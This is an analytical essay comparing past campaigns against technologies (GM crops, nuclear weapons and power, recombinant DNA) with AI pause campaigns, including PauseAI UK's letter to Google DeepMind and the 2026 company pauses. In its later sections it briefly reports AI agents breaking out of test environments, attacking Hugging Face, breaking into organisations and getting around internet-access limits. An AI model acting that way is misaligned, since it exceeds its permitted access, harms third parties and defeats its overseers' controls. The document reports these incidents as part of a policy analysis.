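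In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". GM crops began arriving in Europe around the same time, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. BSE gave Europeans a reason to distrust official assurances about what they ate, though none of these events showed that GM food was dangerous. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

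The protests against genetically modified (GM) food were mostly small. Activists dressed as superheroes occupied offices of Monsanto, the American seed company, while others blocked ships or destroyed test fields. The activists had more influence through shops. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998. European Sources Online reported that Sainsbury's, Carrefour and other large retailers then formed a group to buy GM-free ingredients for their own brands. Soya derivatives were in 60–70% of processed foods at the time, so the retailers' decision threatened a large part of the market for American soya.

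Investors and managers noticed the opposition to genetically modified crops. The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe* quotes an internal Monsanto document describing an "ongoing collapse of public support" in Britain. American soya exports to Europe fell from $2.1 billion in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 1999, according to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*, and Deutsche Bank advised investors to get out of agricultural biotechnology. Schurman (2004) argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that the industry's structure was a main reason the movement succeeded. The supermarkets fit her argument, since they could switch to conventional soya and had little reason to defend Monsanto.

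A group of EU governments could block a new GM crop, because approval needed a qualified majority, a vote in which larger countries count for more. In 1997 some governments began banning crops that the EU had already approved, and after October 1998 the EU stopped approving new ones. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would suspend new authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Six other governments promised to be very cautious. A diplomat told The Independent that there would be a moratorium but that governments could not openly say they would not apply the law.

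The Commission tried several times to restart approvals and gave way each time. In 2002 its spokeswoman conceded that the moratorium had no legal basis and called it "a political problem". The commissioner for health said the issue was consumer choice, not public health. Scott reported in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that the Commission finally approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn on 19 May 2004, after governments had again failed to agree.

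No government formally declared an EU-wide moratorium, so its dates are disputed. Harrison gives 1999 to 2002. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that a moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003, although the EU had denied there was one. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the American trade representative's account of the case, August 2003 is only the date the WTO set up the panel. More than five and a half years passed between the last approval in 1998 and the next in 2004. Approvals had stopped only about two and a half years after the BSE announcement.

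Protest was probably one of several causes that had to coincide. *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* attributes Europe's restrictions to campaign groups strengthened by public outrage and to a regulatory system that let them press their case at several levels of government. Green parties had also entered government in Germany and France, and the industry was weaker in Europe. A paper by Lynch and Vogel, summarised by Just Food, cited estimates that biotechnology companies employed about 39,000 people in the EU and 153,000 in the United States. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* calls the campaigners' success "a rare achievement" that depended on peculiar circumstances.

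Harrison is confident that protest made a real difference, and is encouraged that the change came quickly and without any GM disaster. Campaign groups had been organising since the 1980s, so they were ready when BSE and Dolly caught the public's attention. But they also had allies in government, and in 2023 Harrison saw few politicians supporting an AI pause. Harrison concluded that, for the time being, AI protests could more plausibly raise public awareness than achieve a pause.

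The restrictions long outlasted the moratorium. In 2018 European farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. It took until June 2026 for the European Parliament to adopt lighter rules for plants with limited genetic changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, plants with more extensive changes stay under the existing GM rules.

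The history is discouraging for AI campaigners in two ways. First, a regional halt did not stop GM crops worldwide. European approvals stopped in 1998, but the global area planted with the crops doubled that year. Second, opposition can push investment elsewhere. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, finds that an earlier campaign against biotechnology led some of them to shift investment away from projects in Germany. If an AI company moved its training abroad, most of the danger would remain.

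The case also shows that campaigners can win whether or not they are right about the danger. The trade panel found that the national bans were not based on adequate risk assessments, and most scientists regard approved GM foods as safe.

### The American nuclear freeze campaign

The nuclear freeze campaign asked for an agreement much like an AI treaty. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. No new nuclear disaster set off the campaign, but many Americans were alarmed by the failure of earlier arms-control talks, by Reagan's military build-up after he took office in 1981, and by officials who spoke as if a nuclear war could be fought and won.

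About a million people demonstrated against nuclear weapons in New York on 12 June 1982, thousands of times as many as have attended any march for an AI pause. Petitions for a freeze on nuclear weapons drew several million signatures, and voters in nine states passed referendums supporting one. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. It passed a weakened version in May 1983 by 278 to 149, but the resolution did not bind the president, and the Senate never passed one. Within weeks the House voted to fund the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile.

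Neither superpower froze its arsenal, but Reagan changed his language. He had suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, and later told the protesters, "I'm with you." In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their intermediate-range land-based missiles. START, a treaty to cut long-range weapons, followed in 1991.

Historians disagree about how much credit the campaign deserves. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against the bomb, argues that public pressure pushed Reagan into arms control. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* that Reagan changed course mainly because events in autumn 1983, including a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow, made him fear an accidental war. Paul Lettow stresses that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the campaign began.

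Harrison cites a 1983 remark in support of Wittner's view. Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue and things got "hotter and hotter", he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark suggests that he felt the pressure. It also fits Lettow's view, since a president who did not already like the idea of abolition would have been unlikely to consider such a drastic response. The campaign may have made it politically useful for Reagan to act on a wish he already had.

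A treaty also needed a willing Soviet leader, and Gorbachev came to power only in 1985, after the campaign had peaked. Harrison is therefore right to give protest less credit for the treaties than for Reagan's change of tone. Even if the INF Treaty counts as a success for the campaign, it came seven years after Forsberg's proposal.

### Opposition to nuclear power

In the United States, protest, accidents and cost all worked against nuclear power, and their effects are hard to separate. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site of the planned Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and public opposition grew. But electricity companies had already lost interest in new reactors. Orders fell sharply after 1974, and the last for three decades came in 1978, the year before the accident. Demand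 for electricity was growing more slowly than the companies had expected, interest rates were high, and reactors cost far more than planned.

Opponents could add to those costs. They challenged licences in court and pressed regulators for stricter safety rules, and each year of delay added interest on the money a company had borrowed to build. Seabrook's main owner went bankrupt in 1988, two years before the first reactor began commercial operation, and the second reactor was never finished. But protest doesn't explain the whole collapse, because companies that faced much less local opposition also ran far over budget.

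Germany provides better evidence that politics can end a profitable technology. The German government closed reactors that companies had already built and wanted to keep running. Anti-nuclear protests had been large since the 1970s, and the Green party grew partly out of them. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed to a slow phase-out around 2000. Angela Merkel's government then extended the reactors' lives in 2010, a change worth around €73 billion in extra profits for the energy companies, according to Harrison.

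In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Large protests followed in Germany, the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections, and she ordered a moratorium. That summer parliament approved a full phase-out of nuclear power by an overwhelming majority. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, despite the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Merkel reversed her policy within months of the accident, but protesters had already spent more than three decades building a movement and a party that could threaten her at the polls.

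Italy ran several nuclear reactors and closed the last of them by 1990, after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. Harrison mistakenly describes Italy as a country that never introduced nuclear power, so it is a stronger example of public restraint than the survey suggests.

France also had large anti-nuclear protests in the 1970s, but governments of left and right continued the nuclear programme, and a state-owned company built dozens of reactors. The French heard about the same accidents as the Germans and Italians, but French opponents of nuclear power had no party with comparable power over the government and no referendum through which voters could overrule it.

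### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists have also paused a technology without street protests. In July 1974 eleven researchers led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Although no accident had happened, other biologists had become worried about Berg's own plan to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

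Researchers appear to have respected the request. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The pause had lasted about seven months. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research in the United States, issued formal guidelines.

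The people who called for this pause could carry it out themselves. The signatories included leaders of the field, the industry barely existed, and everyone could expect a decision at Asilomar. Eminent researchers also signed the 2023 open letter on AI, but few of its signatories controlled the laboratories that would have had to stop.

Public pressure came later, in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. A panel of residents heard from experts on both sides and recommended safeguards rather than a ban. The council then let the experiments proceed under local safety rules. The panel resembled the citizens' assemblies that Pull the Plug wants for AI.

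### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

American biotechnology companies lost in Europe even though they spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign. In 2023 Harrison thought that AI companies were probably spending less than that on lobbying. That comparison is now out of date, because it used a valuation of around $30 billion for OpenAI and the leading AI companies have since become far larger. Europe's restrictions also fell largely on foreign companies, whereas an American pause would restrict some of the most valuable companies in the United States.

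Another difference is that AI companies have no comparable substitute for frontier AI. Supermarkets could buy conventional soya instead of genetically modified soya, and DuPont, a leading maker of CFCs, supported international limits once it saw a profit in selling substitutes. But the public would lose less from a pause that spares existing AI tools than from giving up a product altogether.

Rivalry between states is harder to overcome. European countries could reject GM crops without fearing that a rival would use them to gain military power. Sweden and Kazakhstan gave up nuclear weapons, but Sweden's leaders doubted that a small arsenal would deter an attack, and the United States gave Kazakhstan money and technical help to disarm. Neither country was competing to lead the world. The freeze campaign asked the two leading powers to stop together, and they refused.

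Most of the successful campaigns could also point to a visible harm. People had seen Hiroshima, Fukushima or the hole in the ozone layer, which scientists reported in 1985. GM crops are the main exception, although BSE had some of the same effect. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less damage than a reactor meltdown. A reader also pointed out to Harrison that people had used most of these technologies before restricting them. If the first very dangerous AI system escapes human control, people may have no chance to correct the mistake.

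SCoPEx comes closer in this respect. Harvard researchers planned a test flight over northern Sweden that would not have released particles. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, and several environmental groups objected in an open letter, and about a month later the project's advisers put the flight on hold. But as Harrison notes, a university with a small research project gives in much more easily than a company that has invested billions.

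Finally, a lasting AI pause would probably need an international agreement, while European governments could block GM crops by themselves. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited CFCs, shows that such agreements are possible, but it served each country's interests unusually well. Harrison cites an estimate that the United States would have gained about $3.5 trillion, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country had followed the protocol. Campaigners believe that stopping AI is also in every country's interest, but the governments racing to build it evidently don't agree yet.

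### Is AI more like the railways?

Mikhail Samin, who also wants to prevent anyone from building AI that could kill everyone, objected to all of these comparisons in a comment on Harrison's survey. He argued that none of the earlier campaigns had faced companies willing to spend potentially tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers did not see any of those technologies as uniquely important to national competitiveness. He wrote that policymakers see AI as more like railways, which a government will not give up because of protests, though it may try to calm the public.

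Samin wants policymakers to see AI more as they came to see CFCs, which he thinks requires a clear scientific consensus that AI threatens human existence. He therefore argues that protesters should direct politicians to the experts instead of asking them to obey the loudest voices. Otherwise, he warns, campaigners may make claims that companies can easily refute, or win rules that address public worries but miss the real danger. He thinks copying the campaigns against GM crops and nuclear power could do substantial harm.

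Harrison replied that Samin was confusing what companies could spend with what they do spend. The whole technology industry then spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, only part of it on AI. Samin later cited $957 million for the US industry in 2023, a small fraction of tens of billions. Harrison also pointed out that Reagan's security advisers had resisted his arms-control efforts, that some Swedish politicians had considered the bomb vital, and that campaigners had mobilised the public against CFCs as well. And if policymakers could reliably tell scientists from loud activists, they would not have adopted the rules on GM crops and nuclear power that Samin considers mistakes.

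Harrison argues, more convincingly than Samin, that protest can work without scientific agreement. Europe's GM moratorium is a clear example. The first American restrictions on CFCs also came in the late 1970s, only a few years after scientists proposed that the chemicals could destroy ozone and well before anyone reported the ozone hole. Samin replied that public mobilisation helps only if a scientific consensus causes it and protesters point politicians towards that consensus.

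That is too strong as a claim about what moves governments, but it is good advice about what to ask them for. Europe's labelling rules satisfied many people who were worried about GM food, but labels on AI products would not stop a company from training a system it could not control. Harrison's examples also don't refute Samin's point about competitiveness, because none of them shows leading powers giving up a technology that each thought it needed to stay ahead of the other.

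### The campaigns nobody remembers

Harrison looked for cases in which people had said no to a technology, and considered only technologies that had attracted protest. This is a sensible way to show that restraint is possible, but it cannot show how often campaigns succeed. Suppose activists launch 100 campaigns against new technologies and win 10, and historians write about 8 of the wins but only 9 of the 90 losses. Someone who read all 17 histories would conclude that nearly half of such campaigns succeed, when the true share is one in ten.

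The bias can also work in the opposite direction. A reader suggested to Harrison that people forget successful campaigns because the technology later seems doomed anyway, while failed campaigns drag on for years and stay in the news. Harrison agreed that hindsight could have this effect. In 1971 the Senate cut funding for the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, after more than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups lobbied against it. The aircraft also had severe technical problems and rising costs, so people can easily forget the campaign or give it too much credit.

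A fairer test would start with every major technology that companies or governments tried to introduce in a given period, rather than with famous protests. Researchers could then record which technologies met organised opposition and compare the outcomes. Redden and colleagues have done part of this work in a narrower field. They identified 61 automated systems, for purposes such as detecting fraud, that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020, and protest was important in many of the cancellations. To estimate how often protest succeeds, they would also need data on the systems that governments kept despite protest.

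## What have the AI pause campaigns changed so far?

Nobody has shown that an AI company stopped training more powerful systems because campaigners asked it to. There is better evidence that the campaigns had smaller effects. The 2023 open letter drew wide attention to the dangers of AI, and PauseAI's British branch persuaded about 60 politicians to accuse Google DeepMind of breaking its safety promises. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, but security incidents explain those decisions better than protests do. Local campaigns against data centres have so far won more than the campaigns to pause AI.

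### The 2023 open letter

No laboratory paused after the Future of Life Institute's letter, and many signatories had expected that none would. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person.

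Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". A large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. They mainly wanted to tell developers, regulators and the public that AI was moving too fast. Alan Winfield, who works on robot ethics, said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not.

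Only about a quarter of the people they emailed replied, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. By the time of the interviews, critics had spent weeks calling a pause unrealistic, so some signatories may have played down hopes they once had. But the six months the letter asked for had barely begun, so signatories were not yet explaining away a known failure.

If the signatories really wanted attention, the letter looks much more successful. Struckman and Kupiec think it helped make the risks of AI almost as familiar to the public as AI itself. Perilli thought nothing else could have attracted as much press coverage or as many questions from regulators.

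The effect of the pause letter is hard to isolate because OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a week earlier, and ChatGPT had been popular for months. Journalists and politicians would have talked about AI a great deal in the spring of 2023 even without the letter. It probably changed what they talked about, because it gave them a specific proposal to argue over and a list of eminent people who supported it. It is much harder to tell whether any later law or summit depended on the letter.

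Peter Reiner, a neuroethics researcher at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. A manager who wanted another month of safety tests could point to public concern instead of seeming timid. Reiner believed that companies had slowed down somewhat, but he admitted that nobody could know how fast they would have gone otherwise. Perilli doubted that people with a chance to build the first artificial general intelligence would let researchers or ethicists get in their way.

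The letter may also have helped start the protest movement. PauseAI began two months later with the same demand, though its founder might have acted anyway, because GPT-4 itself alarmed many people. There is a good case that the letter drew attention to the risks, but only a weak case that it made companies more careful and none that it produced a pause.

### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI's British branch makes a narrower claim that is easier to check. It concerns the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested AI models for dangerous abilities since November 2023. Testing is most useful before a company releases a model, when the company can still fix the problems testers find. Companies voluntarily give the institute access to models before release.

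Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It had promised at a White House meeting in July 2023 to publish reports on its most powerful new models, and made further safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had broken those promises by not publishing the report. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google said it had not published a report because it considered the release experimental. Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the institute had helped to test the model.

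PauseAI UK published its open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on 29 August, after its members emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. The signatories came from several parties and included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital-rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, according to TIME. The letter called on DeepMind to clarify its commitments on releasing models and working with government testers, and to set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models (MLex, 2025). It did not ask for a pause. DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

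Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) wrote in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that the company had given early access to "bodies like the UK AISI" (the AI Security Institute).

People sometimes overstate what PauseAI claims about the letter's effect. Miller (2026), the organiser of PauseAI UK, notes in *One Year of PauseAI UK* that the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter, but he does not say that the letter caused it. The words "at least partly connected" come from an automatically generated summary that the forum's staff posted under his report.

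DeepMind may simply have gone back to its usual practice. In 2024, the AI Safety Newsletter relayed a Politico report that DeepMind was the only leading laboratory to have given the UK AI Security Institute access before release. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that DeepMind had worked with the institute on testing its most capable models since the institute began. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a lapse, and DeepMind already had reasons to correct it before PauseAI's letter. Journalists had criticised the company in April. In July, a minister told Parliament in a written answer that the institute was discussing safety frameworks with all major developers, including DeepMind, according to the copy in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

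DeepMind and the institute do not mention the letter in their accounts. Google's launch post gives no reason for the early access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, which announced a research agreement in December 2025, describes the agreement as the next step after two years of working together. This silence is weak evidence that the letter had no effect, since a company has little to gain by crediting a protest group. The government has not helped settle the matter. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether other companies had given similar access, a minister refused to provide a "running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

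PauseAI addressed its letter only to DeepMind, so access at other companies gives a better clue to whether the letter made a difference. The 2024 report named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had not shared models before release. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in July 2026 a minister told Parliament that both companies and DeepMind were giving the institute early access to their recent main models. If OpenAI and Anthropic also began sharing models before release, the main cause was probably something common to all three companies, such as steady pressure from the government.

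PauseAI has a stronger claim to having helped make public something that DeepMind had not volunteered. As Miller points out, TIME established in its article about the letter that DeepMind had not given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. In April, Fortune had asked about the institute's role and got no answer. The letter gave a journalist a reason to ask again, with 60 politicians waiting for the reply.

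The letter may also have affected how Google reported its safety tests. The AI blogger thezvi noted that Google published safety results for Gemini 3 with the model instead of weeks later, which is close to what the signatories wanted. He also complained that Google had not named its outside testers. Google's launch post did name several, but Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes them only as "specialist independent groups". Another late report would probably have embarrassed Google more because of the letter, though the criticism in April would have contributed too.

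### Have legislatures taken up a pause?

The DeepMind letter helped PauseAI UK gain access to Parliament. Miller writes that the group proposed and helped organise a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, sent a memo to every MP beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Several MPs who had signed the letter took part. The debate plausibly would not have happened that day without the group's work, which makes it one of the clearer counterfactual effects of any pause campaign.

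But the debate could not decide anything, because it took place in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where MPs debate without voting. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, moved only that the House "has considered AI safety", according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025).

The next day DeepMind and the AI Security Institute announced their research agreement. The debate almost certainly did not influence the agreement, because companies and governments do not negotiate research partnerships in a day. The two months between the DeepMind letter and Gemini 3 left more time for the letter to have an effect, but that is not evidence that it had one.

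PauseAI UK mostly asks Parliament for measures short of a pause. In 2026 it proposed amending a cybersecurity bill so that the institute would hear about cyberattacks that used AI in new ways. It also began campaigning to make developers liable for harm caused by their systems, which Miller thinks is the most useful law that Britain could realistically pass soon. In February it brought Brando Benifei, a main author of the EU's AI Act, to a conference it had arranged in the European Parliament, where he argued that the Act's code of practice could extend to AI systems that companies use internally. These are useful contacts for a group that spends about £100,000 a year, but Miller does not claim that any of them has yet changed a law.

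Security incidents seem to have moved legislators more than the campaigns have. eWeek reported in August 2026 that Britain was considering compulsory tests before release, after AI agents had broken out of several companies' test environments. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to ask the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient "in light of this incident". The incident made an existing question more urgent, since the minister responsible had already said on 8 July, three days before agents attacked Hugging Face, that legislation might eventually be part of the government's approach.

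Compulsory testing would still not be a pause. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. In the United States, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors later that month. No national legislature appears to have passed a pause on training by early October.

A campaign could still matter in a parliament that reacts mostly to incidents, because MPs who ask what to do after one may turn to people who have already briefed them. PauseAI UK is counting on this, since one route to a pause that Miller describes begins with a serious AI accident, after which volunteers press newspapers and the prime minister to consider a global agreement. The summer of 2026 was an early and fairly mild test of that plan, and it led to questions about testing rather than negotiations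 over a pause.

### Why did companies pause some work in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own work during the same summer, after protesters had been demanding a pause for more than three years. The timing does not show whether the protests contributed to these decisions, because warnings and security incidents were happening at the same time as the protests.

| Date in 2026 | Kind of event | What happened |
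|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Protest | Stop the AI Race marches in San Francisco |
| 11–13 July | Incident | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Incident | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations during tests |
| 18 August | Company decision | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 31 August | Company decision | Anthropic reports that it has halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training |
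| Early September | Warning | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Warning | Dario Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 17 September | Protest | About two dozen people rally in San Francisco |
| 20 September | Incident | An OpenAI agent gets around limits on its internet access during training |
| By 25 September | Company decision | OpenAI announces a wider pause for its most capable models |

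The march and the attack on Hugging Face began on the same day, so what the companies stopped is more informative than when they stopped it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and an Axios report describe a pause in reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI was about to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September it suspended training, testing and other use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, such as a web browser. These are the activities in which an agent can break into somebody else's computer. If OpenAI had been giving in to the protesters, it would have had no particular reason to single out tool use.

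Anthropic's decisions fit the same pattern. It halted outside cybersecurity tests a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during such tests. It also paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI's explanation for its September pause also involves an incident, though news agencies disagree about which one. The Press Trust of India, drawing on the company's report, traced the decision to the agent that escaped its internet limits on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it instead to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites. Neither agency attributed the pause to a protest. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had added safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the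 release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits people had set for it.

The longer history is also evidence against protest as the main cause of OpenAI's pause. Campaigners marched, petitioned and went on hunger strike between 2023 and early 2026, and the companies kept training. OpenAI announced the pause about five weeks after its agents attacked another company. The attack gave OpenAI reasons to act that were unrelated to activists, including an angry victim, the risk of lawsuits and a likely investigation by legislators.

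Pressure from employees is a more serious alternative explanation. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) argues that AI workers have unusual power over their employers because few people have their skills. He quotes Hassabis saying that researchers were scarce and that individual researchers therefore had "a lot of power". In 2018, after the press revealed that Google was helping the American military analyse drone footage under the Project Maven contract, thousands of employees signed a protest letter. Within about three months, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

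Workers in the AI industry had similar worries in 2026. Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and employees wrote a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its title resembles that of Amodei's essay, which suggests that managers and staff were discussing the same idea, but doesn't show who influenced whom. Coxon's resignation cannot have caused the August pauses, because he left after the companies had announced them. But for an incident to stop a training run, someone inside the company has to notice what the agents did, argue that it is serious and persuade a manager to accept the delay. The pauses therefore probably depended on both incidents and employees, though only internal records could show how much resistance the employees met.

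*We Must Pace the Frontier* is closer to what campaigners want. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. The proposal for industry coordination resembles Stop the AI Race's demand that each company promise to pause if its rivals do. But Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators can report that a system is dangerous, but neither promise obliges a company to stop training if its rivals stop.

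Amodei's essay also says he was concerned because AI systems were beginning to improve AI systems across the industry. Protesters outside his office had warned of this for months, and he may have noticed them, but he did not need them to tell him because his company could see the change in its own work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

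None of this rules out a smaller role for protest. Reiner's idea of cover may apply better to 2026 than to 2023. If the public already worries about AI, a chief executive can more easily explain a delay to investors, and a company that ignores an incident can expect more anger. Years of campaigning may have contributed to that worry. But the pauses were short or partial, and the companies decided when to end them, while campaigners are asking for a pause that a company cannot end whenever it chooses. OpenAI restarted its largest run after a few weeks and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

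### What other disputes over AI suggest

People have challenged AI systems over many issues besides extinction, often with more success. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) compared 43 of these disputes in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and added cases from two earlier academic studies and the news. From the resulting 87 candidates, they kept those in which identifiable people took concrete action to demand something specific from an identifiable institution.

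One researcher classified every case, and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because a checker had found further documents, and resolved the disagreements by discussion. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer showed new kinds of behaviour. They sorted the results into four levels, and a single dispute could have results at more than one level.

| Level of outcome | What changes | Example |
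|---|---|---|
| Individual | The people affected get money or a corrected decision | British students recover the grades that their teachers gave them, 2020 |
| System | The institution repairs or withdraws the AI system | Stanford's hospital drops an algorithm for allocating vaccines, 2020 |
| Structural | A law, policy or wider practice changes | San Francisco bans city agencies from using facial recognition, 2019 |
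| Minimal or unresolved | Little or nothing | The 2023 pause letter |

Pi and colleagues classify the 2023 letter as having a symbolic outcome or none, though their notes also credit it with encouraging discussion of regulation and safety audits. They treat the case as finished within the year, so they would miss any later effects. They put Guido Reichstadter's 2025 hunger strike outside Anthropic in the same category because they found no sign that the company had responded to him.

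In 16 of the 43 cases, the institution abandoned all or part of the disputed system. This share is not a success rate, because the sample started with many successes from one of the two academic studies that supplied cases, which was about decisions to discontinue algorithms. The researchers also relied on public sources, which are more likely to cover dramatic disputes than complaints that had no effect. The study is more useful for comparing cases.

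Pi and colleagues link five factors to success. Challengers do better when they can trace a clear harm to a particular institution, and when a broad coalition makes the dispute visible. They also do better when the institution has an alternative that lets it give way without losing much, and when a court or regulator can enforce the result. How they frame the problem also matters. The researchers argue that strength in one factor does not make up for weakness in another, so a large coalition may still lose if nobody can enforce its demand.

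The quickest victories had several of these advantages. In 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, the results that British school-leavers use to apply to university. Students could see what it had done to them and who was responsible, and the government could go back to teachers' assessments, which it did within days. The pause letter's signatories were in almost the opposite position. They warned of future harm and asked companies to stop work those companies expected to build their business on.

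Pi and colleagues think that both of these obstacles held the letter back, but their own cases suggest that the second matters more. In three of them, people stopped something because of harm they feared. Google's employees won their campaign against Project Maven by objecting to what it might lead to. A coalition of 26 organisations persuaded San Francisco to ban city agencies from using facial recognition. Apple dropped a plan to scan photographs on users' phones for images of child abuse after critics warned about privacy, before it had introduced the feature. But Google could do without one military contract and Apple could sell phones without the scanner, while an AI company that stopped training new models would risk its whole position in the market.

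Project Nimbus supports this reading. Google and Amazon agreed in 2021 to supply computing services to the Israeli government for $1.2 billion. Workers again signed letters and demonstrated, but the contract barred the companies from withdrawing in response to a boycott. The companies kept the contract, even though these employees had similar skills and used similar methods to those who had opposed Maven.

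The five factors also help explain the difference between PauseAI's letter to DeepMind and the 2023 letter. PauseAI UK accused a single company, DeepMind, of breaking specific promises, and DeepMind could meet much of the request by doing what it had done before, so a favourable response was likely. This also makes it harder to credit the letter with any change, because companies are most likely to grant requests they were already close to granting. Campaigners who choose easy demands will tend to win more often but change less with each win.

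Pi and colleagues warn that a victory may not last. Disabled people in Idaho challenged a secret formula that the state used to set their care budgets. The state agreed in 2017 to replace the formula but had not fully done so by 2025, when a court held the state in contempt. San Francisco voters weakened the rules on police surveillance five years after the city's ban on facial recognition. An AI company would have far more money at stake than Idaho or San Francisco did, so a campaign that won a pause would have to keep checking that companies obeyed it.

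The researchers drew the five factors from 43 cases and did not test them on others. Cases with clear harms also tend to attract courts and coalitions, so it is hard to tell which advantage mattered. The researchers advise groups that oppose future harms to collect evidence and win procedural rights before demanding that an institution withdraw a system. They suggest coordinated requests for government records as one method. This is sensible for a long campaign, but it will not appeal to people who think dangerous systems may arrive within a few years.

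### Local opposition to data centres

Data centres, the buildings that house the chips for training frontier AI, are a more promising target because companies need planning permission to build them. A town can refuse permission even if there is no national law or treaty.

Pi and colleagues include a case from Peculiar, a small town in Missouri where the developer Diode Ventures planned a $1.5 billion data centre. Confidentiality agreements stopped elected officials from telling residents the details. Residents found out about the project in early 2024 and organised against it. A woman from Chesterton, Indiana, who had helped defeat a similar project, gave them her campaign materials. In October the town's board removed data centres from the list of permitted land uses, which ended the project.

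The residents had most of the advantages the 2023 letter lacked. They knew who wanted to build and where, they objected to effects on their own land and surroundings, and their board had the legal power to say no. They could also agree on the demand without agreeing about AI. A resident who disliked the secrecy could vote with a neighbour worried about the environment.

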